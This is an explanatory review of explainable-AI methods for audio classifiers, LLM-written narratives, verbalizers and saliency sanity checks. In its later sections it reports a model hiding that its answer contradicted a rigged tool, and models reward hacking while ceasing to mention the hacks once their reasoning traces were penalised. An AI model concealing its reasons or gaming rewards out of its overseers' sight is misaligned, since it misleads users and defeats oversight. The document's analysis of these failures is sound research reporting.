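Many sound classifiers take as input a *spectrogram*, a picture of a recording in which time runs from left to right, frequency runs from bottom to top, and brightness shows loudness. A heat map can cover a spectrogram as easily as a photograph, but a spectrogram of a barking dog doesn't look like a dog. Haunschmid and colleagues also point out that a single instrument shows up as several separate bands and that different sounds can overlap at the same spot, so a highlighted patch may not correspond to any one thing a person would hear.

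Even telling sounds apart by their spectrograms is difficult. *AudioViewer* (2020), which is about making speech visible rather than explaining AI, tested people on pictures of different sounds. They answered correctly 66.2% of the time with spectrograms and 86.4% of the time with images that a neural network generated from the sounds.

Specialists can learn more from these maps. In *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell male from female speakers in recordings of spoken digits. The heat maps were strongest at low frequencies, which suggested that the network relied on the pitch of the voice. To check, they rescaled the frequencies so that men's voices had roughly the pitch of women's, and vice versa. Accuracy fell from about 96% to 20%, so the network now usually named the opposite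 gender. The maps had highlighted the right cue, but interpreting them took knowledge of acoustics. When the network's task was to recognise the digits, even Becker and colleagues struggled to connect the highlighted areas with speech sounds. In a user study reported in a later version of their paper, people could interpret audible explanations better than visual ones.

### Playing back the evidence

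The simplest way to make an explanation audible is to play people the part of the recording that mattered. Haunschmid and colleagues' *audioLIME* applies LIME to music. A separation program splits a song into sources such as vocals, drums, bass and piano. audioLIME then remixes the sources in every combination, with each one on or off, and runs the classifier on each mix. Fitting a weighted sum to the results gives each source a weight, and the user can listen to the source with the highest weight. Four to six sources produce only 16 to 64 mixes, so audioLIME can try them all and avoid the instability of random copies.

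Haunschmid and colleagues tested audioLIME with a musical version of the husky experiment. They trained classifiers to tell guitar from piano on clips in which drums always accompanied the guitar and never the piano. On new clips with the same pattern, accuracy was over 99%. When they put the drums with the piano, accuracy fell to 13% for one set of classifiers and 5% for another. For clips that the classifiers labelled "guitar" in this reversed test, audioLIME ranked the drums as the most important source in 99.4% to 100% of cases, depending on the set of classifiers and the separation program. This is good evidence of faithfulness, because the researchers had planted the cue and knew the right answer. However, the test favoured audioLIME, because the cue was one of the sources it could switch off.

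The method also gave scattered results for untrained classifiers, as it should, but Haunschmid and colleagues saw this only by looking at many clips together. A single explanation of an untrained classifier can look reasonable, and a lay user would normally get only one.

audioLIME can't explain what it is about a source that matters. When Haunschmid and colleagues applied it to a music tagger's "hip-hop" label, vocals came out on top, but the result didn't reveal whether the tagger responded to rhythm, pitch or something else in the voice. The method also needs sources that a program can separate. A cough has only one, so a relative called CoughLIME switches regions of the spectrogram on and off, as *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026) describes in a comparison of audible explanations for detecting disease in poultry.

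*Listen to Interpret* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2022) builds explanations from learned sound patterns rather than named sources. The system first learns a fixed set of simple patterns, 80 or 100 depending on the data. It approximates a spectrogram X as the product of two tables with no negative numbers, X ≈ WH. Each column of W is a pattern, such as a particular hiss or ring, and each row of H records when that pattern occurs and how strongly. A second network then takes the classifier's activations as input and produces H. This network is trained to make WH rebuild the recording and to make a simple calculation on H reproduce the classifier's decision. The explanation consists of the patterns that contribute most to this imitated decision, turned back into sound.

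Parekh and colleagues measured fidelity and faithfulness separately. On a collection of 50 kinds of everyday sound, the imitation's top answer matched the classifier's 65.7% of the time, so about a third of the explanations were for decisions the imitation had not reproduced. To test faithfulness, they removed the chosen patterns from the recording and ran the classifier again. With the most generous selection, the probability of the original answer fell by a median of 0.113, compared with less than 0.0001 when they removed the same number of random patterns. The chosen patterns clearly mattered more, but a typical drop of 11 percentage points suggests that plenty of evidence for that answer often remained in the recording.

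Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, train a network to cut the evidence out of the spectrogram directly. The network reads the classifier's activations and produces a *mask*, M, which marks each spot on the spectrogram as kept or removed. In training, it minimises

λ₁L(f(M⊙X), y) − λ₂L(f((1−M)⊙X), y) + R(M)

where y is the classifier's decision and f is its output. L is small when the output agrees with y, and R discourages large masks. The kept sound, M⊙X, should therefore lead to the same decision, and the removed sound, (1−M)⊙X, should not. The program converts the kept part back into audio for the user.

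In recordings with added white noise, the mask covered only about 6% of the spectrogram. Removing that 6% lowered the classifier's score for its original answer by 0.33 on average, almost as much as removing the whole recording (0.34). Other results were weaker. On everyday sounds with background noise, the classifier gave its original answer to the kept sound alone only 42% of the time, which was still better than Grad-CAM (33%) and Listen to Interpret (at most 15%). These comparisons favour the method somewhat, because it is trained to do almost exactly what the tests measure. The method also did well on a different kind of test, in which Paissan and colleagues randomized the classifier's layers. Its masks lost their focus, while the Grad-CAM maps barely changed.

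### Sonification

*Sonification* is a different way of using sound. In its most common form, a designer assigns data values to properties of a sound such as pitch or loudness (Enge, Elmquist and colleagues, 2024, *Open Your Ears and Take a Look*). A home monitor could play a higher note the more confident the model was that a sound was an alarm, but the listener would have to learn what the note meant. If the monitor instead played back the part of the recording that triggered the decision, the listener might hear at once that the sound came from a kettle.

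Sonification also requires design choices, much as a colour scale does. A designer can make pitch rise evenly with the model's confidence or much faster near the top, so the same change in confidence will sound small or dramatic depending on that choice. Enge and colleagues adopt a definition that requires the rule for turning data into sound to be precise and repeatable, but such a rule can still mislead listeners.

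Researchers don't always use the word "sonification" this way. In *Explainable Acoustic Scene Classification*, Bicer, Götz and colleagues (2022) use it for playing back parts of the original recording, filtered using Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation maps of photographs barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the model, so a clear recording from such a filter is not in itself evidence that the classifier used those sounds.

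### Concepts inside audio classifiers

In *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, Das and Hitzler (2026) tried to attach readable concepts to single neurons, which earlier researchers had described with synthetic pictures. They trained one classifier on five music genres and another on five instruments, then studied the 32 neurons in the last layer before each classifier's output.

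They first tagged three-second clips. Clips in the top quarter for average signal energy were tagged "Loud", and those in the bottom quarter "Soft". Other pairs included "Bright" and "Dark", for sounds dominated by high or low frequencies. For each neuron, they then collected the clips that activated it strongly and those that activated it weakly. A program searched for a logical combination of tags that fitted the strong group and excluded the weak one. For one neuron in the genre classifier, it found "Bright and not Rich", where "Rich" means a wide spread of frequencies.

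Das and Hitzler tested these descriptions on ten new clips per neuron. They kept a description if at least half of the clips that matched it activated the neuron strongly, then checked on further clips whether matching sounds activated it significantly more than other sounds did. Descriptions of 7 of the 32 neurons passed in the genre classifier and 9 of 32 in the instrument classifier, so most neurons still have no confirmed description. The tags are also only rough stand-ins for what people hear, and "Bright and not Rich" would mean little to someone who doesn't know the definitions. Even a correct description doesn't specify how much the neuron contributed to calling a song jazz.

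### What listeners made of the explanations

Parekh and colleagues played 15 people audible explanations of street sounds from New York. For each clip, participants heard one explanation from Listen to Interpret and one from SLIME, an older method that switches segments of time or frequency on and off. They rated from 0 to 100 how well each explanation matched the part of the recording that belonged to the predicted class. Listen to Interpret did better for music and dogs, and less certainly for alarm signals. SLIME did better for machinery impacts. Neither method was clearly better for the remaining classes.

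This question measures plausibility. Parekh and colleagues had also chosen only clips in which the predicted sound was audible, so a participant could give a high rating to any clean recording of a dog, whether or not the classifier had relied on the bark. They warn that an understandable explanation need not be faithful.

Paissan and colleagues put much the same question to 15 people, and asked them to consider sound quality as well. They also tried a *fine-tuned* version of their method, with extra training that pulls the kept sound closer to the original recording, and a *selective* version that applies this training only where the mask already resembles the recording. For mixtures of two everyday sounds, the results were:

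| Method | Kept sound alone gives the same answer | Kept sound alone raises confidence | Average rating by listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listenable Maps | 81% | 61% | 64.0 |
| Listenable Maps, fine-tuned | 70% | 38% | 66.7 |
| Listenable Maps, selectively fine-tuned | 74% | 46% | 67.2 |
| Listen to Interpret | 35% | 5% | 50.8 |

Listeners gave their lowest ratings to the least faithful method, but among the three versions of Listenable Maps they slightly preferred the two that did worse on these faithfulness measures. The ratings cover only five mixtures, so a gap of about three points could easily be due to chance. If the gap is real, designers who tune audio explanations to please listeners will lose some faithfulness. *LMAC-TD* (2024) aims for better sound quality by generating the explanation directly as a sound wave.

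Zhang and Lim ran a larger experiment that measured both whether explanations improved people's answers and whether people liked them. Their system, *RexNet*, recognises emotions in recordings of actors reading neutral sentences such as "kids are talking by the door". It offers three kinds of explanation. A coloured bar above the words shows which moments mattered (saliency). In a counterfactual recording, the same speaker says the same sentence with a different emotion. A list of cues compares the two recordings in everyday terms, such as higher shrillness or a lower speaking rate.

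Zhang and Lim recruited 175 people online and excluded 14 who never played a recording. Participants heard each clip and divided their confidence among eight emotions without seeing the model's answer. They had either no explanation or one of four combinations of explanations. Those who had counterfactual recordings and cues put significantly more confidence in the correct emotion than those with no explanation (p = 0.0007). Counterfactual recordings alone had a weaker effect that missed the researchers' strict threshold of 0.005 (p = 0.016). Neither the saliency bar nor all three explanations together helped, even though participants rated the three together as helpful. In earlier interviews with 14 people, one participant thought the coloured bar showed changes in the speaker's tone.

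These results are stronger evidence about teaching people to recognise emotions than about faithfulness. RexNet was supposed to generate the counterfactual recordings, but a classifier recognised the intended emotion in only 30.7% of them, against 12.5% for guessing, so Zhang and Lim used real recordings by the same actors instead. An angry version of a sentence helps people recognise anger whether or not it reflects how the model works. They also selected only cases in which the model was right and its explanations were coherent. The experiment therefore can't separate understanding the model from understanding the speaker, or show what happens when the model is wrong.

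Much of the other work on sound has involved no listeners. Haunschmid and colleagues tested audioLIME only on classifiers, and Das and Hitzler leave human evaluation of their concepts to future work. Mishra, Stoller and colleagues (2019) also left human evaluation to future work in *GAN-Based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*, where they generated artificial examples that strongly activate a singing detector and displayed them as spectrograms. *Listening with Attention* (2026), which traces a speech recogniser's words back to moments in the recording, lists the lack of a user study among its main limitations. The two listening tests with 15 people each, and the larger experiment on emotions, did not examine whether lay listeners notice when an explanation plays them the wrong evidence.

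## How are they turned into words?

An audible explanation usually contains part of the recording that the classifier received. A written explanation need not contain anything from the input, and a language model can write a fluent one for any decision. Its faithfulness depends largely on what the language model had to work from, and four arrangements are common:

| Arrangement | What the writing model works from | What ties the text to the decision |
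|---|---|---|
| Narrated scores | The input, the decision and a list of attribution scores | The scores, if they are faithful and the text reports them correctly |
| Outside justification | The input and the decision | Nothing beyond the decision itself |
| Self-explanation or reasoning trace | Its own calculations and the text so far | One network produces both the text and the answer, though they can still disagree |
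| Verbalizer | Activations from the deciding model | The activations, if the text describes them correctly |

### Narrating attribution scores

The scores usually come from *SHAP*, which gives each fact about an input a positive or negative score for how much it raised or lowered the model's output. SHAP starts from the model's average output, reveals the facts one at a time, and records how the output changes after each one. A fact's score is the average of its changes over every order in which the facts could be revealed. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output.

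Suppose the lender's four income bands are equally common, and half the people in each band live in a favoured postcode. The average applicant gets 2.5 points for income and 2 for postcode, or 4.5 in total. The refused applicant in band 2 has 2 points, all from income, so SHAP assigns −0.5 to her income and −2 to her postcode. A language model could turn this into "Your postcode lowered your score a lot, and your income lowered it a little", which faithfully describes her score.

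The letter would be different if the software had applied SHAP to the decision, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. Income would then get 0, because it never changes the outcome, and postcode would get −0.5. A setting that the applicant will never see therefore determines whether the letter mentions income.

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with two parts, both using the language model GPT-4o. One part, the *Narrator*, receives a short instruction, a note on what the model being explained predicts, and the facts with the largest SHAP scores. In one example, a house has 2,090 square feet of living space (SHAP score +16,382.07) and a second floor of 983 square feet (+16,216.99). The Narrator writes that the living space raises the predicted price by about $16,400 and that the second floor adds about $16,200. Users can include a few handwritten samples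 to show the style they want.

The *Grader* then marks the text for accuracy, completeness, style and length. If the marks are too low, the system can withhold the text and show an ordinary chart instead. On 50 test cases, the Grader's accuracy marks agreed with human marks 96% of the time. Zytek and colleagues used it to compare different sets of samples, with each quality marked out of 4:

| Samples given to the Narrator | Accuracy | Completeness | Style | Conciseness |
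|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| Five handwritten | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| One handwritten, three machine-written | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 |

The samples made the text shorter and closer to the style users wanted, but less accurate. The machine-written samples lowered accuracy less, perhaps because the program kept only those that got full marks from the Grader for accuracy and completeness. Grading errors may also explain part of the drop. In the two best settings, the Grader failed every text about one set of PDF files, probably because the samples used phrases such as "larger file size" and the Grader had no information about typical sizes. It also rejected a correct sentence about a poisonous mushroom.

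Even a perfect accuracy mark would show only that the text matches the SHAP scores, because the Grader never examines the model that made the prediction. *How good is my story?* (2024) describes a similar check, in which a second language model extracts the claims from a narrative for comparison with the SHAP table. The paper acknowledges that this check measures faithfulness to the model only if the table is itself fully faithful. Attribution methods often give conflicting results for the same prediction, so the table's faithfulness can't be assumed.

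### Stories that go beyond the scores

The Narrator's sentences about the house mostly restate numbers. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) calls such texts descriptions and uses "narrative" only for a story that links the facts to the decision through cause and effect. A story is easier to follow, but the writing model has to supply the causal links because a SHAP table doesn't contain any.

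In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the SHAP table for a prediction and asked for a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made that prediction. They limited the story to eight sentences and required a summary at the end, partly because earlier research suggested that these features make a narrative more persuasive.

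In one story that Martens and colleagues printed, GPT-4 explains why a model refused a loan. The story correctly gives the applicant's overdrawn account as the largest factor against him. But it says that he lives in his own house, although he rents, according to his form, and it describes savings of less than 100 German marks as "significant". It ends by suggesting that the decision reflects the AI's emphasis on financial stability, which is GPT-4's own interpretation. Martens and colleagues printed the first story they got instead of picking the best one, so such errors may not be rare.

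In a survey, 66 members of the public found the stories convincing in 93.2% of cases. Data scientists found them convincing in 77.8% of cases, and five objected that the stories made assumptions that might be wrong. The data scientists had also seen the SHAP scores, while the public had only the story and a list of the facts, so the public could not have noticed a misreported score. In the journal version, *Tell me a story! Narrative-driven XAI with Large Language Models*, more than 78% of a general audience also found stories based on counterfactuals convincing.

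These figures measure plausibility, but Martens and colleagues also tested understanding. They asked 68 lay people about a model that judges creditworthiness, showing them a story for some questions and a SHAP chart for others:

| Task | Correct with a story | Correct with a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predict the effect of changing two facts | 64.7% | 48.5% |
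| Pick the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |

The first two differences were statistically significant. The largest one probably overstates the benefit, because every story had to end with a summary and the task was to recognise a summary. The second task is better evidence because participants had to infer something about the model's behaviour. On a fourth question, participants made their own credit decision and agreed with the model 44.1% of the time with either format. The stories therefore seem to have helped people understand the explanation without making them more likely to agree with the model.

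### Justifying a decision from outside

A designer can skip the scores, give a language model the application and the decision, and ask it for the reasons. This takes little effort and works with any model, but the language model has no information about how the decision was made. If it is told that the lender refused the applicant in band 2, it may well cite her income, because that is a common reason for refusing a loan.

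The text would also be the same for any two models that made the same decision. Suppose one lender's model refuses her because of her postcode and a rival's refuses her because of her income. Both lenders would send the language model the same form and the same word, "refused", so it would have no basis for giving them different reasons, though it could guess correctly for one of them.

Martens and colleagues compared stories written with and without information from the model that made the decision. For photographs that an image classifier had mislabelled, they blurred one object at a time until the label changed. In one case, the classifier had labelled a lighthouse as a missile, and blurring a cloud changed the label. Given this result, GPT-4 wrote that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. Without it, GPT-4 attributed the error to the lighthouse's long shape against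 the sky.

Both stories sound reasonable, but only the first mentions the cloud, which Martens and colleagues had shown to affect the decision. The missile trail is GPT-4's untested explanation of why the cloud mattered, and the classifier may have responded to something else about it, such as its brightness.

Participants wrote their own explanation for each photograph and then compared it with GPT-4's. They found GPT-4's explanation at least as convincing as their own in 75.4% of cases when it used the blurring test, and in 66.8% when it didn't. GPT-4 could therefore persuade people most of the time without any information about how the classifier had reached its answer.

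### Self-explanations and reasoning traces

The model that answers a question in a chatbot can also explain its answer, which is called a *self-explanation*. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. If the explanation comes after the answer, it cannot have influenced the answer. The model can draw on some of its earlier calculations as it writes the explanation, so it has more information than an outside writer. But it can also imitate the explanations people write without using those calculations.

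A *reasoning trace* comes before the answer and can therefore affect it. If a model has to multiply 17 by 24 and writes "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68", it can add the two results to get 408. But it may have already computed the answer internally before writing the steps, in which case the steps only appear to have produced it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model left out where its answer came from. A user asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict, so the user would naturally assume the number came from the tool. Two methods of examining the model's activations suggested that it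 had already worked out 491 while reading the question.

When users see only a summary of the trace, that summary can also omit a step that decided the answer. Even a perfect summary can't supply a reason that the trace left out.

### Verbalizers

A *verbalizer* is a language model that describes another model's activations in sentences. It doesn't depend on what that model writes, so it could in principle reveal reasons missing from the reasoning trace.

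One type, called an *activation oracle*, answers questions about activations. To train one, researchers could, for example, give a model a text saying that the user is a nurse, record an activation, and pass it to the oracle with the question "What is the user's job?" They then train the oracle to answer "nurse". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that researchers can train an oracle only on questions they can already answer. Researchers usually don't know a model's hidden reasons for a decision, so when someone asks about those, the oracle has to generalise from easier questions.

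### Natural Language Autoencoders

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, introduced in May 2026, don't need known answers. They translate an activation into text and then try to recover the activation from the text alone. This takes three copies of the same language model: the *target*, which the researchers want to understand, the verbalizer, and a *reconstructor*. Training repeats four steps:

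1. The researchers run ordinary text through the target and record an activation from one of its middle or later layers.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one word, and writes a description.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a new list of numbers.
4. A program measures how far the new list is from the original and adjusts both models to reduce the difference.

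The quantity that training minimises is the average squared error:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, z is the description, AR(z) is the activation the reconstructor produces from z, and E means the average over many activations and descriptions. To calculate the error for one activation, the program subtracts the reconstruction from the original number by number, squares the differences and adds them up. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but in an example with only two, if the original is (4, 2) and the reconstruction is (3, 1), the error is 1² + 1² = 2.

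To make the result easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄. This gives the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

If the average activation in the example is (1, 1), guessing that average gives an error of 3² + 1² = 10. The reconstruction's error is 2, so the fraction for this one activation is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and always guessing the average would score 0.

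An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has not been trained on activations in place of words, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a *warm start*. They cut texts off at random points and have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarise the text before the cut. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This brings the fraction of variance explained to about 0.3 to 0.4.

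The main training uses *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that get a high reward. In the version for publicly available models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the descriptions that lead to better reconstructions get higher rewards. By the end of training, the fraction reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

The score measures reconstruction, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the statements in a description are true. The squared error does not directly reward faithfulness or even readability. Training does discourage omissions, because leaving out something important will probably make the reconstruction worse. But an invented detail does not increase the error if the reconstructor has learned to ignore it. The two models could even develop a private code in which "rain" stands for something unrelated to weather, and the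 error would be just as low.

The descriptions stay readable mainly because of the warm start and a penalty on the verbalizer for drifting too far from ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of a private code, but the writing got worse during training, and the descriptions often made false claims about the text given to the target.

Researchers are the main users for now. At Anthropic, they used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that it was persistently treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

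The researchers could confirm that idea because they had the training data, which a member of the public would not have. In its announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for general themes and checking them by other methods. Anyone can try a demonstration on several freely available models, but the method takes too much computation to run on every word of a long conversation, since the verbalizer writes hundreds of words or word fragments for each activation. Anthropic also describes the method as turning "Claude's thoughts into text", which could lead a lay reader to mistake the output for a transcript. The output is a description by a second model, which was rewarded in training for helping a third model recover the activation, a list of numbers.

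### Why training can favour convincing text

Developers commonly train chatbots by having people compare two answers and choose the better one. The training makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer people prefer. Herman warned that people give higher grades to explanations that match their expectations, and in chatbot training such judgments also shape what the model later writes.

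Suppose a chatbot takes over the lender's decisions and learns to write the refusal letters in this way. If people prefer "your income is too low" to "you live outside the postcodes we favour" in seven comparisons out of ten, training will push the chatbot towards the income letter, even if nobody intends to deceive borrowers.

Automatic rewards can cause a similar problem. A model in training sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call *reward hacking*. If the model mentions the shortcut in its reasoning trace, developers may be tempted to penalise the trace. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it.

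Google applied this kind of penalty by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

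If the 26% increase applies to the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. On that reading, unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. The drop in hacking-related terms therefore made the model's behaviour look far better than it was. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests the penalty caused the change, although the affected run was small and was not part of any model Google released.

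Anthropic made the same mistake as Google, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. While Anthropic was training Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, a technical error exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward calculation and went unnoticed for a long time. Training could therefore have rewarded traces for how they looked, though the exposure alone doesn't prove that the models learned to hide their reasons.

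## How do researchers test whether a heat map or rule reflects the model?

Nobody can look up the correct heat map for a photograph, so researchers test heat maps indirectly. They can scramble the model's parameters and check whether the map changes, or remove the parts that the map marks as important and check whether the decision changes. They can also build a model whose reasons they already know and check whether the map matches them. The same method sometimes passes one of these tests and fails another.

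### Scrambling the model

Suppose somebody replaced the points in the lender's formula with random numbers, and refused applicants still got letters giving low income as the reason. The letters could not be describing the formula, because they didn't depend on it. Adebayo and colleagues based two tests for heat maps on this idea.

In the first test, researchers replaced a trained image classifier's learned numbers, called *weights*, with random ones. They started at the output layer and worked back towards the pixels, computing a new map at each stage. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a coat might be labelled "shoe". They trained a network on these labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that stays the same after the shuffle can't explain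 how the model connects images with labels. For example, if a model trained on randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same heat maps of CT scans as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps don't explain how either model reaches a diagnosis.

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps partly by *rank correlation*, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights did, so these methods passed the weight test. Guided Backpropagation, whose maps resemble an edge detector's, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM.

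Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. The rank correlation between its signed maps and the originals fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but its unsigned maps still showed the outline of the bird in the photo. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst judging by eye could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one.

### Does a failure show that a method ignores the model?

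The first dispute was about the measurements. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), an early version of this work, reported that untrained networks produce maps similar to those of trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly, who had helped to invent Integrated Gradients, disputed this for their method in *A Note about* (2018). The early version used pictures of handwritten digits, which are nearly 80% black. When Integrated Gradients starts from a black image, it gives black pixels a zero, and these shared zeros push the rank correlation between the maps towards 1, even if the remaining numbers are random.

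Ignoring the signs also made the maps look more alike. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0. When they ignored the signs but left out the black pixels, it fell to about 0.4, staying above 0 because the method multiplies by the pixel values, which are the same for both networks. They stressed that they had not shown the maps to be trustworthy.

Adebayo and colleagues replied in their full paper, which reports correlations with and without signs. The two sides now largely agree that scrambling the network changes the map's signed values, but that a picture drawn without signs can hide the change. Sundararajan and Taly accept that people see the picture and not the numbers, so the original warning still applies to lay viewers.

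In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of multiplying by the pixel values. Without this step, SSIM, a standard measure of image similarity, fell by almost half after scrambling. For a classifier of film reviews, the explanations changed after scrambling with or without the multiplication. Such a network represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the program sums the attributions across the list, so much of the pattern cancels out. A method that fails on photographs may therefore pass on text.

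Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images can also make a method fail the test. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, an untrained network may respond mostly to the digit because the picture contains nothing else. The correct map for a trained network also highlights the digit, so the two maps can match even if the method works properly.

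To avoid this, Yona and Greenfeld put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. One came from a group of five classes that determined the label, and the other from a group that was irrelevant to it. In their printed examples, Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed this test after failing the original. They still agree that an explanation should depend on the model, but they doubt that this requirement is strict enough to separate good methods from bad ones.

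The type of network also affects the results. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tried four methods on three systems that find objects in photographs. Sensitivity to scrambling depended more on the system than on the method. All four methods, including Guided Backpropagation, got the same high score on a system called EfficientDet-D0. Guided Backpropagation works by modifying a network's ReLU steps, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the method produced ordinary gradients. The scores come from visual judgements of only 15 detections for each combination of method and system. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) likewise concludes that a failure on one task does not show that a method ignores the weights in general.

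### Can a useless map pass?

A method that drew random specks would do very well on the scrambling test, because two sets of random specks look different. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this for SSIM, a measure of image similarity, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Gradient maps are speckled, so noise may explain part of their good results.

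Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map *should* keep some of its pattern when only the upper layers are random. They write the network as

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ is the intact lower part and g is the scrambled upper part. If φ doesn't respond to a patch of lake in the background, f can't respond to it either, whatever g does. A faithful map must leave the lake blank both before and after the scrambling. A noisier map would change more and get a better score.

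Binder and colleagues then compared the scrambling test with a removal test, which covered parts of the image with a blurred copy. In the removal test, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the order in the scrambling test. They therefore advise against using the scrambling test alone to rank methods.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried two repairs. The first averages the maps for 50 slightly altered copies of each image to remove some noise before the comparison. This slightly narrowed the largest gap between methods, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

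The second repair doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how disordered a map is before and after all the weights are random:

score = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Here e is the original map, ê is the map after scrambling, and ξ is *entropy*. The program calculates entropy by sorting a map's values into bins and computing −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of values in bin i. If scrambling raises the entropy from 2 to 3, the score is 0.5. A method that always draws random specks should score about 0, because its maps are equally disordered before and after scrambling. None of the ten methods was consistently best across the networks and data sets that Hedström and colleagues tried.

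Researchers still use the scrambling test, but more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as one diagnostic among several, and its results depend heavily on the choice of measure. After the last three layers were randomized, one method's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, but an SSIM of only about 0.45 to 0.56. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a smooth map kept a similarity of 0.963 by one measure after scrambling, although the overlap between its most important tenth of patches and the original's was 0.109, barely above the 0.10 expected by chance.

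### Removing what the explanation marks as important

If an explanation is faithful, removing what it marks as important should change the decision. The rule "approve income bands 3 and 4, refuse bands 1 and 2" has 90% fidelity, since it matched the lender's decisions on 90 of 100 applicants, but it fails this test. If a tester changed each applicant's income band and kept the postcode the same, no decision would change. Moving each applicant into or out of a favoured postcode would reverse all 100 decisions.

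For a heat map, a program ranks the pixels from most to least important and replaces them in that order, for example with black. The *deletion score* is the average class score along the way:

Deletion = (1/d) Σₖ f(x with the top k pixels replaced)

Here d is the number of pixels and k runs from 1 to d. A low value is good, because it means that the class score fell quickly. The *insertion score* works in the opposite direction. The program starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the most important pixels first:

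Insertion = (1/d) Σₖ f(replacement image with the top k pixels restored)

A high value is good. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, follow the custom of using zeros for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion. They also trained a network to draw maps that get the best possible insertion score. Their maps scored well, but a good result on a test is weaker evidence that a method is faithful in other respects if the method was trained on that test. Møller and colleagues also report good results on other measures, including the scrambling test.

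Researchers who study text often use two related quantities. If x is the full text and r is the set of words that the explanation selects, then

Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a "positive" score of 0.9, and the explanation selects the word "superb". If the score is 0.3 without that word and 0.85 with that word alone, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.05. Both results are good, because comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency, in this form, should be low. But if the review also contained "brilliant", that word could keep the score high after "superb" was removed. Comprehensiveness could then be low even if the classifier had relied on "superb", just as occlusion missed the eyes when either one was enough.

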